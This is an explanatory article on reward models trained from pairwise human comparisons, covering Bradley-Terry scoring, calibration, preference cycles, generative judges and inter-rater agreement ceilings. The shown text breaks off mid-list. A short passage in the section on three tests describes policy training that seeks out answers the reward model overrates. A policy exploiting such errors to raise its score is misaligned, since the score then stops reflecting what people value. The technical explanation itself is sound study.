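# Reward models trained on pairwise comparisons as automated judges of payoffs

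## What payoff judgment is and what automating it would require

A reward model is a neural network that reads an AI system's output, usually text, and returns a number estimating how good people would find it. People compare thousands of pairs of answers, each pair to the same request, and pick the better answer in each. The network is trained to give the chosen answers higher numbers. Developers use reward models to train chatbots because they can't afford to pay people to read every answer a chatbot writes during training.

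In economic terms, the number a reward model outputs is a payoff. Some economists argued in 2018 that artificial intelligence lowers the cost of prediction but leaves people to judge what the predicted outcomes are worth. A reward model is an attempt to automate that judgment too.

### Prediction and judgment

*Prediction, Judgment and Complexity* (Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb, 2018) starts from the textbook account of choice under uncertainty. A decision maker picks an action x without knowing the state of the world, θ. The payoff, u(x, θ), depends on both. A prediction is a signal s that narrows down θ by replacing the prior probabilities F(θ) with sharper ones, F(θ | s). The decision maker then picks the x with the highest expected payoff, ∫ u(x, θ) dF(θ | s).

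Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb, three economists at the University of Toronto, use "judgment" to mean working out what each action would be worth in each state. Textbooks take these payoffs, u, as given. In the economists' account, judgment supplies knowledge of u, while prediction supplies knowledge of the state, θ. The more exact term "payoff judgment" comes from their 2025 paper *The Economics of Bicycles for the Mind*, which distinguishes it from "opportunity judgment", the ability to notice that something could be improved.

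A bank deciding whether to approve a credit card transaction is one example of payoff judgment. If the bank knows whether the transaction is legitimate or fraudulent, the decision is easy. If it is uncertain, it also needs to know how bad it would be to approve a fraudulent transaction or refuse a good customer.

Suppose, as an invented example, that a bank earns $2 by approving a legitimate transaction, loses $100 by approving a fraudulent one, loses nothing by refusing a fraudulent one, and loses $20 in annoyance and lost business by refusing a good customer. The bank should then refuse whenever the chance of fraud exceeds about 18%. Now suppose the refused customer was at a hotel desk abroad and cancels the card a week later, so the refusal costs $100 instead. The cut-off rises to about 50%. The bank should refuse a transaction with a 30% chance of fraud under the first set of payoffs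 and approve it under the second, even though its fraud detector is no better or worse. The bank can't determine from past fraud records alone, however many it has, whether the right figure is $20 or $100.

Similarly, in radiology, a machine might report that a mass in the liver has a 66.6% chance of being benign, a 33.3% chance of being malignant and a 0.1% chance of not being real. These percentages don't determine what a biopsy is worth in each of the three cases.

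### What better prediction does to the value of judgment

Judgment in this theory takes time and effort. In the formal model, a decision maker chooses between a safe action with a known payoff and a risky one whose payoff in each state is unknown until they think it through. Each period of thinking about a state succeeds only with some probability, and delay reduces the value of the eventual payoff. Agrawal and colleagues assume that the safe action looks better on average before any thinking. Even perfect prediction therefore has no value without judgment, because knowing which state is coming does not help someone who doesn't know whether the risky action pays off in it.

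Prediction saves effort because the decision maker can think about only the state that is coming. According to the paper's summary, prediction and judgment are complements (more of one raises the value of the other) as long as judgment is not too difficult. In the underlying proposition, the relationship depends on how quick judgment is. If judgment is very slow, decision makers don't use it. Over a middle range, the two are complements. If judgment is very quick, decision makers would have thought through both states anyway, and the two become substitutes.

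*Exploring the Impact of Artificial Intelligence* (Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb, 2018), a second paper from the same year, defines judgment differently, as what people exercise when they cannot describe the objective well enough to code it. The risky action may have a hidden attribute that a thoughtful person would notice but a programmer could not have listed beforehand. The paper finds that better prediction raises the returns to noticing hidden costs and lowers the returns to noticing hidden opportunities.

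To see why, suppose a firm has a safe project worth 10 and a risky one worth 14 in good conditions and 0 in bad ones, with each equally likely. These numbers are also invented, but they satisfy the paper's assumptions. A hidden attribute could raise or lower the 14 by 8. Without a prediction, the risky project is worth 7 on average, so the firm chooses the safe one. Discovering a hidden cost wouldn't change that choice, but discovering a hidden opportunity would raise the average to 11 and make the firm switch. Now suppose a reliable forecast predicts good conditions. The firm takes the risky project by default, so discovering a hidden opportunity would only confirm its choice. Discovering a hidden cost is now valuable, because it reveals that the risky project would pay only 6, and the firm switches to the safe one. For someone equally good at spotting both, better prediction raises the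 value of judgment only if the risky option's possible loss, measured against the safe payoff, is more than twice its possible gain.

The same paper shows that a person who cannot watch every decision will watch those where hidden attributes matter most and leave the others to the machine's prediction, including some that the person would have decided better. A machine can therefore end up with authority over decisions without having learned any judgment.

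### When machines learn to predict judgment

In 2018, Agrawal and colleagues wrote that, beyond rudimentary experiments in closed environments, AI had no way to impute a human's utility function, and they assumed that finding payoffs "is not a prediction problem". *The Value of Judgment*, a chapter of their book for managers, gives as the reason that only humans can express the relative rewards of different actions.

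They did allow that people could encode a judgment after making it. If a situation comes up often enough, somebody works out the right action once and programs it in. If a situation is too rare or unclear for anyone to do better than a default, a machine can apply the default as well as a person can. Human judgment is then needed only for the situations in between.

The next chapter of *Prediction Machines* (Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb, 2018), "Predicting Judgment", describes another route. Human drivers brake in a way that passengers find comfortable, and engineers had to teach Waymo's self-driving cars to do the same. Driving involves thousands of such decisions, too many for anyone to write a rule for each, so developers train the car instead.

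*Exploring the Impact of Artificial Intelligence* defines judgment as an intervention nobody can describe, but its conclusion says this definition holds only at a given moment and conjectures that machines can learn to predict some of these interventions. When a person overrides the machine because of a hidden cost, the override becomes data. With enough overrides, the machine can infer when such costs arise and stop recommending the risky action in similar circumstances, so prediction replaces judgment in those cases. A firm could speed this up by showing predictions more often so that people react to them, or by withholding predictions to see what people do unaided.

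Agrawal and colleagues also listed what might stop a machine from learning human judgment. It needs a willing human trainer, and workers who suspect that they are training their replacement have a reason to sabotage the training. Some events are too rare to learn from, such as presidential elections, which come only every four years. People may also refuse to hand over the data. Agrawal and colleagues added that human judgment is biased, so having less of it might improve decisions, though a machine that learns from biased judgments might also make the bias worse.

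Others disagreed about how far this could go. The economist Andrea Prat argued in *Comment on "Prediction, Judgment, and Complexity"* (2019) that judgment is a different kind of problem, which analysis of big data cannot solve. A reviewer of the book at the Bayesian Investor Blog (2019) thought the book's division sound for the near term but expected more data and computing power to automate most judgment over many decades, by having an AI predict what a human would say. Apart from the time scale, that is close to a description of a reward model.

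*The Economics of Bicycles for the Mind*, a more recent paper by the same authors, still gives humans an advantage in judgment, but attributes it to their ability to adapt to the case at hand. Automation requires people to specify judgment before the task begins, and the paper counts training data as one way of doing so. Because this fixed judgment cannot adapt, the automated system's payoff judgment equals the human's multiplied by a factor between zero and one. The paper assumes that the factor is usually below one, and supports this with examples such as medical diagnosis, but does not estimate it. Fraud detection, the example used to introduce judgment in 2018, reappears as an early success of automation because its judgment requirements were minimal and stable. That seems fair, since a bank that has settled its four payoffs can apply them to millions of transactions.

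Goldfarb went further in a 2026 interview on the economics podcast Justified Posteriors, *Avi Goldfarb on Prediction Machines*. He agreed that with enough data a machine can in principle learn to predict judgment, and that people then "move up the stack" to whatever judgment remains. (He credited the idea to Prat's comment, which in print argues nearly the reverse.) He named three obstacles: data are scarce, tastes change, and nobody observes what would have happened if a different action had been taken. When one of the hosts replied that humans have the last problem too, he accepted the point. He also observed that a company choosing an AI vendor hands that vendor its understanding of what matters, so whose judgment the machine has learned is a practical question as well as a philosophical one.

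Kevin Bryan, a colleague of theirs at Toronto, told Justified Posteriors that judgment had always been a "sliding scale". An AI with enough data on how much someone dislikes rain can predict what an umbrella is worth to that person, and so takes over the judgment. He still thought judgment was a real constraint in 2026, because developers of the major language models make no serious attempt to have them learn each user's preferences. But he thought the difficulty organizations have in rebuilding themselves around AI was a bigger constraint.

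Economists' formal models mostly keep the older division of labor. The abstract of *Training AI for When Humans Will Use It* (Bryan and Gans, 2026) begins, "AI predicts; humans use its predictions to make decisions." In *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms*, Gans (2026) examines whether developers should build preferences into an algorithm during training or apply them afterwards to a neutral prediction. To apply them afterwards, the bank would train a detector to give an accurate probability of fraud and consider the cost of a wrongful refusal only when making the decision. Gans finds this approach at least as good for any decision maker who maximizes expected payoff. It is especially useful where objectives may shift, because the bank can change the costs it uses without retraining the detector. However, building the preferences in can be better when people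 apply the decision rule badly. Training a chatbot to raise a reward model's score also builds preferences in, and they are hard to remove afterwards.

### Reward models as an attempt to learn payoffs

The policy is the model that writes the answers. The term comes from reinforcement learning, where it means whatever turns a situation into an action. A rater is a person who compares two of the policy's answers and says which is better. The reward model learns from those comparisons, using a simple statistical assumption about how scores produce choices, and can then score answers that no rater has read. A held-out rater is a person whose choices the developers keep out of the training data and use to check the reward model's scores.

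In terms of the economists' definition, the answer is the action x and the score serves as the payoff. The network infers the payoff function from people's choices, assuming that they choose what they value more, so nobody has to write the function down. Judgment thus becomes a problem of predicting which of two answers a person would pick. This also eases some of the limits from 2018. Raters are willing to train the network and are paid to do so, and developers need not wait for rare events because they can write any two answers and ask which is better.

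The match is not exact, though, because u(x, θ) gives the payoff of an action in a known state, and a rater comparing two answers to a medical question does not know the state. She sees the text but not what happens to the patient who follows it, so her choice mixes a prediction of whether the advice is right with a judgment of how much it would matter if it were wrong. The reward model learns this mixture, including the rater's mistakes.

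### Three tests

How far a reward model has automated payoff judgment depends on three things, and a model can do well on one while failing another.

One test of a reward model's score is whether it predicts the judgments of raters who were not in its training data. If a bank trains a system on one manager's refusals and it can't predict another manager's, the system has learned one person's habits. Its accuracy should be compared with how well the two managers predict each other's decisions, because disagreement among raters limits how well any single score can match them all.

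An automated judge must stay reliable when someone uses it to choose answers. Picking the best of a thousand answers is harder than predicting which of two ordinary ones people prefer, because the top-ranked answers include ones the model overrates as well as good ones. Training a policy against the model searches for overrated answers even more persistently. Prat saw the same difficulty in fraud detection, where applicants adapt to a bank's screening and the data the bank used to build its detector no longer describe new applications.

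A reward model could match every rater perfectly and still misjudge payoffs, because rater approval may not track the actual outcome. Prat gives the example of university admissions. An algorithm trained on past students can forecast an applicant's grades fairly well, but the university wants graduates who will add to its reputation and finances decades later, and nobody knows quite how grades relate to that.

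## How pairwise choices become a payoff score

A reward model starts out as a language model. Developers replace the layer that produces words with one that produces a single number, then train the network on raters' choices. The formula that connects scores to choices comes from the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry, who published it in 1952 as a way to rank things from paired comparisons.

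### Collecting the choices

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI built InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. About 40 contractors judged outputs for prompts that mostly came from OpenAI's customers. To collect comparisons faster, OpenAI asked raters to rank four to nine outputs at once. A ranking of K outputs contains K(K−1)/2 pairwise comparisons, so four outputs give 6 and nine give 36. The 33,000 training prompts would therefore have produced between about 200,000 and 1.2 million comparisons.

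These comparisons are strongly correlated. A rater who puts one output at the top of nine creates eight comparisons with a single decision. When Ouyang and colleagues shuffled all the comparisons together, the network overfitted after one pass through the data, fitting the training examples at the expense of new ones. They fixed this by training on all the comparisons for a prompt together. This also takes much less computation, because the network processes each output only once per ranking. They averaged the loss over the comparisons in each ranking, so a prompt with nine outputs counts no more than a prompt with four.

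Anthropic collected comparisons for *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) by having raters chat with a model that offered two responses at every turn. For the helpfulness data, raters picked the more helpful and honest response. For the harmlessness data, they tried to provoke the model and picked the more harmful response, so the developers had to treat the chosen response as the worse one.

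Some developers start with public votes instead of hired raters. In *WorldPM*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025) built about 15 million pairs from Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer forums. They paired two answers to the same question and treated the one with more net votes as preferred. They trained on these pairs first, then did a smaller round of training on human preference datasets.

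### The Bradley-Terry model and the loss

The last layer of a language model normally converts the model's internal representation of a text into a probability for each possible next word. A reward model replaces this layer with one that computes a single weighted sum. This sum is the score r(x, y), where x now stands for the prompt and y for the output. Ouyang and colleagues used a reward model with 6 billion parameters, even though their largest policy had 175 billion, partly because training a reward model of that size could be unstable.

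Nobody tells the network what the score should be. It has only the choices to learn from, so developers need an assumption about how scores produce choices. In the Bradley-Terry model every item has a positive strength, and an item's chance of winning a comparison is its share of the two strengths. An output with strength 4 beats one with strength 1 in 80% of comparisons. As the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains, it is common to write the strength as e^r, which lets the score r be any number, positive or negative. The probability that a rater prefers y1 to y2 then becomes

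P(y1 preferred to y2) = σ(r(x, y1) − r(x, y2)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

The function σ turns any gap between two scores into a probability between 0 and 1. Its inverse turns a probability P back into a gap, ln(P/(1 − P)), which is the logarithm of the odds. A choice people make 80% of the time has odds of 4 to 1 and implies a gap of ln 4, or 1.39. A choice they make 95% of the time has odds of 19 to 1 and implies a gap of 2.94.

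The network learns by reducing a loss, which for each comparison is

−log σ(r(x, preferred) − r(x, rejected)).

The loss for each comparison is the negative logarithm of the probability of the rater's choice, as calculated from the scores. It is small when the chosen option scores well above the other, and grows quickly as the rejected option's score rises above that of the chosen one.

| Probability of choosing the higher-scored output | Score gap | Loss if the rater chooses it | Loss if the rater chooses the other |
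|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 80% | 1.39 | 0.22 | 1.61 |
| 95% | 2.94 | 0.05 | 3.00 |
| 99% | 4.60 | 0.01 | 4.61 |

Suppose 100 raters compare the same two outputs and 80 choose the first. The average loss is lowest when the first output scores about 1.39 higher, because a wider gap would lower the loss on the 80 choices by less than it would raise the loss on the other 20. Developers often have only one choice for each pair, though, and the loss on a single choice keeps falling however wide the gap gets. The gap stays finite because the same network also scores similar pairs, and a wide gap raises the loss if raters sometimes choose the other way on those. An implied 80% is therefore a frequency across pairs that the network treats as alike, and it pools raters who may want different things.

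### What the scale means

*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a theoretical text on deep learning, describes reward-model training as logistic regression on score differences and warns against reading the raw score as an absolute utility. Adding 5 to the score of every output for one prompt leaves the score differences for that prompt unchanged, so the probabilities and the loss also stay the same. The scores could therefore be shifted by a different constant for each prompt without changing how well the model fits the training data.

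A score therefore has no natural zero. If a poem scores 3 and an answer to a tax question scores 1, the poem isn't necessarily better for its reader than the tax answer, and neither is necessarily better than no answer. Ouyang and colleagues shifted their scores so that answers written by their own raters averaged 0. This gives the scale a convenient reference point, but a single shift for the whole model cannot correct constants that vary from prompt to prompt.

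Each extra point of difference between two outputs' scores multiplies by e, about 2.7, the odds that people choose the higher-scoring one. The Elo rating system in chess is nearly identical, and Bai and colleagues equate one point of reward-model score to roughly 174 Elo points. The difference in scores measures how consistently people choose one output over the other, not how much the choice matters.

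The bank from the card-fraud example needs to know how much better one choice is than the other. Approving a legitimate transaction was worth $22 more to it than refusing, and refusing a fraudulent one was worth $100 more than approving. The cut-off for refusing depends only on these two differences and is a fraud probability of 22/(22 + 100), or about 18%. The bank doesn't need to measure the payoffs for legitimate and fraudulent transactions from a common zero, but it does need the ratio of 22 to 100.

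Now suppose the bank asks raters which action is better, first for a transaction they know to be legitimate and then for one they know to be fraudulent, and they pick the sensible action 99% of the time in both cases. A reward model trained on these choices would learn a gap of 4.60 for each. With equal gaps, the cut-off is a 50% chance of fraud, so the bank would approve a transaction with a 30% chance of fraud that it should have refused. More raters would not help, because even correct answers don't include the dollar amounts.

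The score gap partly reflects value if people choose less consistently when two outputs are close in value, which is the intuition behind the model. But consistency also depends on how easy the difference is to see. Raters might reject a poem with an obvious spelling mistake 95% of the time and a medical answer with a wrong dose buried in its fourth paragraph only 60% of the time. The score gap would then be 2.94 for the spelling mistake and 0.41 for the wrong dose.

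Developers often discard the evidence they have about how strong a preference is. Anthropic's raters could mark how strongly they preferred a response, but Bai and colleagues dropped the comparisons with the weakest available preference and weighted the rest equally, so a slight improvement counted as much as a large one. The Stack Exchange pairs also leave out answers with equal votes. *Act-Adaptive Margin* (2025) criticizes the standard loss for treating all pairs the same, regardless of how much they differ in quality.

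### Are the probabilities right?

A reward model is well calibrated if the probability implied by each score gap matches how often raters choose the higher-scoring output. For example, they should choose it in 80% of pairs with a gap of 1.39. Bai and colleagues checked this using about 140,000 comparisons from before the project's final, weekly updated stage, reserving 35% of them for testing to get better statistics.

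Reward models trained only on helpfulness data were very well calibrated. Those trained on a mixture of helpfulness and harmlessness data were slightly under-confident, meaning that raters picked the higher-scoring output somewhat more often than the score gap implied. This supports the Bradley-Terry assumption, since a gap learned from one set of choices need not predict frequencies in another. But the result applies only to the same kinds of prompts, outputs and raters as in the training data, and to pairs on which raters had more than the faintest preference, because Bai and colleagues had removed the rest.

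The scores were less reliable for high-scoring outputs. When Bai and colleagues looked only at pairs in which both outputs scored above a threshold, pairwise accuracy fell as they raised the threshold. They gave three reasons: good outputs may be harder to tell apart, the training data contained few of them, and two high-scoring outputs tend to have similar scores. The last reason would lower the accuracy of even a perfectly calibrated model, since a small gap between scores predicts that raters will split. So the fall in accuracy doesn't prove bad calibration, but it does mean that the scores give less guidance among the best outputs, which developers most want to rank. For this reason, Bai and colleagues expected diminishing returns from training a policy on the scores.

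A calibration curve is also an average, so it can hide errors that cancel out. *Calibrated Preference Learning* (Thies, Bengs and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of weather forecasts that put the chance of rain at 30% in two different seasons. If it rains on 20% of those days in one season and 40% in the other, the forecasts look right overall but are wrong in both seasons. Similarly, a reward model could be over-confident about medical advice and under-confident about poetry while its overall curve looked perfect. Thies and colleagues also tested reward models on a popular benchmark and found that calibration correlated strongly but not perfectly with accuracy, so a developer who picks the most accurate model will usually get trustworthy probabilities too.

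Later work is less positive than Bai and colleagues were. *CE-RM* (2026) cites studies that found that Bradley-Terry reward models are poorly calibrated and generalize poorly from one prompt to another. The poor generalization is unsurprising, because their training never compares outputs to different prompts.

### Choices that no score can fit

If A scores higher than B and B higher than C, then A must score higher than C. People's choices need not follow this rule and can form cycles. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) attributes these cycles to different qualities dominating different comparisons. For example, a rater might pick the more accurate of two answers unless they are nearly equal in accuracy, in which case she picks the shorter. Suppose A is the longest and most accurate answer, B is shorter and slightly less accurate than A, and C is shorter and slightly less accurate than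 B. She prefers B to A and C to B, but A and C differ enough in accuracy that she prefers A to C.

Researchers have argued since at least the 1960s about whether individuals choose in cycles, but *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) points out that a group can do so even if none of its members does. Suppose one rater ranks three answers A, B, C from best to worst, another ranks them B, C, A, and a third ranks them C, A, B. Two of the three raters prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. This is known as the Condorcet paradox in voting theory. A Bradley-Terry model fits these data best by giving all three answers the same score. It therefore predicts a 50% chance that a rater prefers A to B, B to C, or C to A, although the true figure is 67% in each case.

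*Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (2025) proves that a score can reproduce the majority's choices if and only if those choices contain no cycles, such as majorities preferring A to B, B to C, and C to A. This limit applies to any payoff function, including the economists' u.

The Bradley-Terry model requires preferences to be free of cycles and their strengths to be consistent with one another. If people choose A over B 80% of the time and B over C 80% of the time, the score gaps add up to 2.77, so they should choose A over C 94% of the time. If they choose A over C only 80% of the time, the order is still consistent, but no set of scores fits all three frequencies. With equal numbers of comparisons, the best fit predicts about 73% for the two neighboring pairs and 87% for A over C, so each prediction is off by around seven points.

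It is hard to say how much cycles reduce a reward model's accuracy in practice. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models*, found that a Bradley-Terry reward model did no better than guessing on cyclic preferences, but they built the test set to contain cycles. Ordinary training data may hide cycles. A rater who ranks nine outputs for OpenAI cannot record a cycle, even if pairwise questions would have revealed one, and neither can a rater who sees only two outputs per prompt.

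### Reward models that compare two outputs directly

One way to allow cycles is to give the network both outputs at once and train it to predict which one the rater chose. Since it never scores either output alone, its predictions don't have to fit a single ranking. Zhang and colleagues describe two drawbacks. Fully ranking K outputs takes on the order of K² comparisons, while a scoring model needs only K scores. For 16 outputs, that means 120 comparisons instead of 16 scores. The prediction also depends on which output comes first in the text, and shuffling the order during training reduces this effect but doesn't remove it.

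Zhang and colleagues' alternative gives each output a list of numbers instead of a single score. In the simplest case, each output has two numbers, (a, b), and the gap between outputs 1 and 2 is a1·b2 − b1·a2. If b is the same constant for every output, this reduces to an ordinary difference of scores, as in the Bradley-Terry model. If three outputs are instead points evenly spaced around a circle, each beats the next, as in rock-paper-scissors. The network still processes each output only once. Zhang and colleagues report near-perfect accuracy on their cyclic test set and consistent gains over Bradley-Terry models on RewardBench, a standard benchmark for reward models. More recently, *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (2026) proposed explicitly separating preferences into a part that a score can represent and a cyclic part.

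These models can predict that A beats B, but they don't assign A a value of its own, so they lack the property that made the reward model look like a payoff function.

### Reward models that write before they judge

Most recent work concerns generative reward models, which keep the language model's ability to write. Given a prompt and two outputs, the model writes a verdict, usually after some reasoning, and developers train it so that the verdict matches the rater's choice. This training distinguishes it from an LLM judge, which developers only prompt.

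In *PrivacyAlign*, Tamber, Puri and colleagues (2026) collected comparisons of messages that AI agents might send on a user's behalf, some of which leaked private information. Their reward model writes a short line of reasoning, labels each message as leaking or not, and gives the pair a score from −2 to +2. They kept the information that Bai and colleagues discarded by counting a tie as 0, a slight preference as 1 and a clear one as 2, then averaging over raters to get the target score. They also present each pair in both orders. On 200 held-out comparisons, where the model had to predict either message or a tie, training raised the accuracy of three models from 43–52% to 77–83%.

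*Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) reports a similar increase in accuracy on a dataset of creative writing preferences, from 60.0% for an off-the-shelf model to 83.2% after training. At every size tested, models that reasoned before answering were more accurate than models that gave only the answer, though the gap varied.

It is difficult to turn a written verdict back into a number. In *RRC*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) trained a scoring model and a generative one from the same small Llama model on the same comparisons. The generative model was much better at picking the preferred output, but most of its advantage disappeared when they used it to train a policy. Policy training needs a number for each output, usually the probability that the model assigns to the verdict "A" when A is compared with a reference output. Writing out the reasoning first improves the verdict,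 but after several sentences explaining why A is better, that probability is often close to 1 whether A is slightly or far better.

Wang and colleagues therefore ignore the probability. They sample a group of outputs for one prompt, have the model compare them with each other, and reward each output by its number of wins. The written verdicts can themselves form cycles, so they ask for each verdict several times and override the least supported ones until a consistent order remains. The policy trained this way scored 41.3% on AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark judged by another AI model, compared with 35.8% when they used the probability.

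A win count is even less like a payoff than a Bradley-Terry score is. The same output might win seven comparisons in a weak group and none in a strong one, even though it is worth the same to the user. Win counts are acceptable for training, where the aim is to favor the better outputs in each group, but they would be useless for judging whether the best output is good enough to act on.

Other designs try to keep both the reasoning and the score. *Learning Latent Reasoning Traces for Scalar Reward Models End-to-End* (2026) uses one model to write the reasoning and another to read it and produce the scores. Its ranking formula becomes the Bradley-Terry model when there are only two outputs. *CE-RM* trains a generative model to evaluate one output at a time. *RightDiff* (2026), by contrast, makes the comparison more explicit. Its model lists the differences between two outputs, derives criteria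 from them, and judges each criterion before giving a verdict.

People can also inspect written reasons, unlike a bare score of 1.39, but the reasons may not accurately explain the verdict. *RightDiff* cites recent studies showing that a reward model can choose the right output without evaluating it faithfully. Some developers now train reward models to give correct reasons as well as correct verdicts.

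## How accurate a model can be when raters disagree with each other

Raters often disagree about the same two outputs, so a pairwise accuracy of 73% might be poor or might be as good as any model could achieve. Developers usually compare it with inter-rater agreement, the share of comparisons on which two raters choose the same output. They rarely have correct answers to check the raters' choices against, so agreement is their main evidence that those choices are more than noise.

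A model that learns from people's choices can agree with them more than they agree with each other, but many researchers treat inter-rater agreement as a ceiling. The main hypothesis of *Multilingual Twitter Sentiment Classification* (Mozetič, Grčar and Smailović, 2016) was that agreement between raters approximates an upper bound on a classifier's performance. Richie, Grover and Tsui (2022), in *Inter-annotator agreement is not the ceiling of machine learning performance*, found the claim in journal articles, university lectures and textbook slides, even though 20 published systems had already exceeded inter-rater agreement. They also describe researchers who paid for a new dataset of word similarities because models had reached inter-rater agreement on the old datasets, though the old ones may still have been useful.

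### Where the ceiling is

Suppose a share p of raters prefers output A to output B. Two raters chosen at random both pick A with probability p² and both pick B with probability (1 − p)². They therefore agree with probability

p² + (1 − p)².

If a fraction p of raters prefer response A to response B, a model that always picks the majority's choice matches a randomly chosen rater with probability max(p, 1 − p). When p is 80%, the model matches a rater 80% of the time, but two randomly chosen raters agree only 68% of the time. The model does better because it never takes the minority side, which one rater in five does. The model's match rate equals the agreement rate between raters only when raters are unanimous or evenly split.

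If a is the average agreement between two raters across a test set, the best possible model's accuracy lies between a and ½(1 + √(2a − 1)). It reaches the upper limit, which is then the majority share, when every pair splits raters in the same proportions. A mixture of easy and hard pairs with the same average agreement gives a lower accuracy, because the formula for the upper limit rises more and more slowly as a increases. The accuracy falls to a when every pair is either unanimous or evenly split.

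Here are three sets of pairs on which two raters agree 73% of the time:

| How raters split | Accuracy of the best possible model |
|---|---|
| Every pair splits 84 to 16 | 84% |
| Half the pairs split 95 to 5, half 67 to 33 | 81% |
| 46% of pairs are unanimous, the rest are coin flips | 73% |

A reward model with 73% accuracy would be 11 percentage points below the limit in the first case and at the limit in the last.

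Developers need at least four raters per pair to tell these cases apart. With two raters, they can measure only the average agreement. Adding a third doesn't help, because all three would agree on about 60% of pairs in both the first case and the last. Four raters would split two against two on about 11% of pairs in the first case and 20% in the last.

Small panels also make pairs look more predictable than they are. Three raters always produce a majority of at least two to one, so even when each rater is equally likely to choose either option, the average majority share is 75%, although no model can beat 50% accuracy. *Bias-Corrected Ceilings of Emotion Predictability from Human Label Variation* (Inoshita, 2026) compared ways of correcting for this on a dataset of emotion labels with about 3.4 raters per text. With seven emotion categories, the estimated limit on accuracy ranged from 61%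 to 74% depending on the method, so the same classifier could appear close to the limit under one method and far from it under another.

The derivation assumes that raters are interchangeable, choose independently and never declare a tie. If raters copied each other, they could agree on every pair while an outside model did no better than guessing. The derivation also assumes that the model doesn't know who the rater is. A model that knew one rater always picks the shorter answer could exceed the ceiling when predicting her choices. The ceiling applies only to the group of raters and the instructions that produced the choices.

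### A model that beats its own raters

Richie and colleagues tested the ceiling claim with simulated raters. Two raters sorted items into two classes, and the probability of each choice depended on a single number attached to the item. Each rater labeled half of 1,000 training items, and a simple statistical model learned from the combined labels. On 100 new items, the raters' agreement with each other was 0.16 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The model's average agreement with the raters was higher, at about 0.35.

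Both raters followed the same rule, so the simulation could equally describe one person labeling the test items twice. A model's accuracy can therefore also exceed a person's agreement with herself. If she picks one output in each pair 84% of the time and the other 16%, she agrees with her own earlier choice 73% of the time, while a model that always predicts her usual choice matches her 84% of the time.

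In a second experiment, Richie and colleagues gave the raters different thresholds, so that one was more inclined to say yes. This increased the model's lead, because it learned a compromise that was closer to each rater than they were to each other. The model could still exceed inter-rater agreement when the raters were fairly consistent (a kappa of about 0.6), but it fell short in some cases where they relied heavily on information it didn't have. Richie and colleagues suspect that people kept believing inter-rater agreement limits model accuracy because older models missed so much of what people respond to that they usually fell short of it anyway. Agreement and model performance were also correlated across simulations, so low agreement is a reason to expect low accuracy even though it doesn't set the limit.

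### What the agreement figures measure

Raw agreement includes choices that match by luck. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

If raters choose each of two outputs half the time, guessing would produce 50% agreement, so 73% agreement gives a kappa of 0.23/0.50, or 0.46. If they can also declare a tie and use all three options equally often, guessing would produce 33% agreement, and the same 73% gives a kappa of about 0.60.

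Kappa can be very low despite high raw agreement if nearly everything gets the same label. In *Gold vs. Translation* (2026), three raters gave each test question one of two labels. On one set, pairs of raters agreed 89% of the time, but the kappa was 0.25. Those two figures imply that raters used one label about 92% of the time, so they would have agreed on 85% of items by chance. Pairwise comparisons largely avoid this problem, because developers can shuffle which output comes first to keep the choices balanced. In *Counting on Consensus*, a guide to these measures, James (2026) recommends reporting confidence intervals and analyzing where raters disagree.

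Other measures compare a rater or a model with a majority. Lyu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *HREF*, had four people judge each of 1,752 pairs of responses, with ties allowed. To calculate leave-one-out agreement, they checked whether each person's choice matched the most common choice among the other three, then averaged the results. They scored automated judges against the most common choice in each of the same groups of three. People scored 67.0% and the best automated method 69.4%. However, that method combined the techniques that had done best in each category on the same data, which inflates its score. The best single technique scored 67.9%.

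A figure based on a majority is not comparable with raw agreement between two people, as the two extreme cases from the derivation illustrate:

| Measure | Every pair splits 84 to 16 | 46% unanimous, the rest coin flips |
|---|---|---|
| Two raters agree | 73% | 73% |
| One rater matches the majority of three others | 79% | 73% |
| Best possible model matches one rater | 84% | 73% |
| Best possible model matches the majority of three raters | 93% | 73% |

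In the first case, a developer who reported 93% accuracy for the model next to 73% agreement for people would exaggerate the model's lead. A fair comparison measures both against the majority (93% and 79%) or both against a single rater (84% and 73%). Evaluators should also leave a rater's own vote out of the majority when scoring her. If every rater is equally likely to pick either option, she matches the majority of a three-person panel that includes her 75% of the time, rather than 50%, because her own vote counts toward it.

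Resnick, Kong and colleagues (2021), in *Principled Evaluation with Human Labels*, argue that evaluators should usually score a model against one rater at a time and average the results. Choosing the unpopular output disappoints far more people when raters split 95 to 5 than when they split 55 to 45, but accuracy against the majority label counts both errors equally. With scoring against individual raters, the first error lowers expected accuracy on that pair by 90 points and the second lowers it by 10.

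Resnick and colleagues also propose a measure called rater equivalence, the size of the smallest panel of people that outperforms the model. Suppose again that every pair splits raters 84 to 16. One person predicts another's choice 73% of the time, the majority of three people predicts it 79% of the time, and the majority of five predicts it 82% of the time. A model with 80% accuracy would do better than three people voting and worse than five.

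### Tests for replacing a rater

Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, offer a statistical test of whether a model can stand in for a human rater. They designed it for LLM judges, but it works equally well for a reward model. The test needs at least three raters and usually 50 to 100 items. It has four steps:

1. Set one rater aside. For each item, calculate the share of the remaining raters who agree with the model and the share who agree with the excluded rater.
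2. Count how often the model does at least as well as the excluded rater, and how often the rater does at least as well as the model. Ties count for both.
3. Use a t-test to check whether the model's figure is above the rater's figure minus an allowance, ε. The allowance reflects how much cheaper the model is.
4. Repeat this for every rater, correcting for the number of tests. The model passes if it beats at least half of them.

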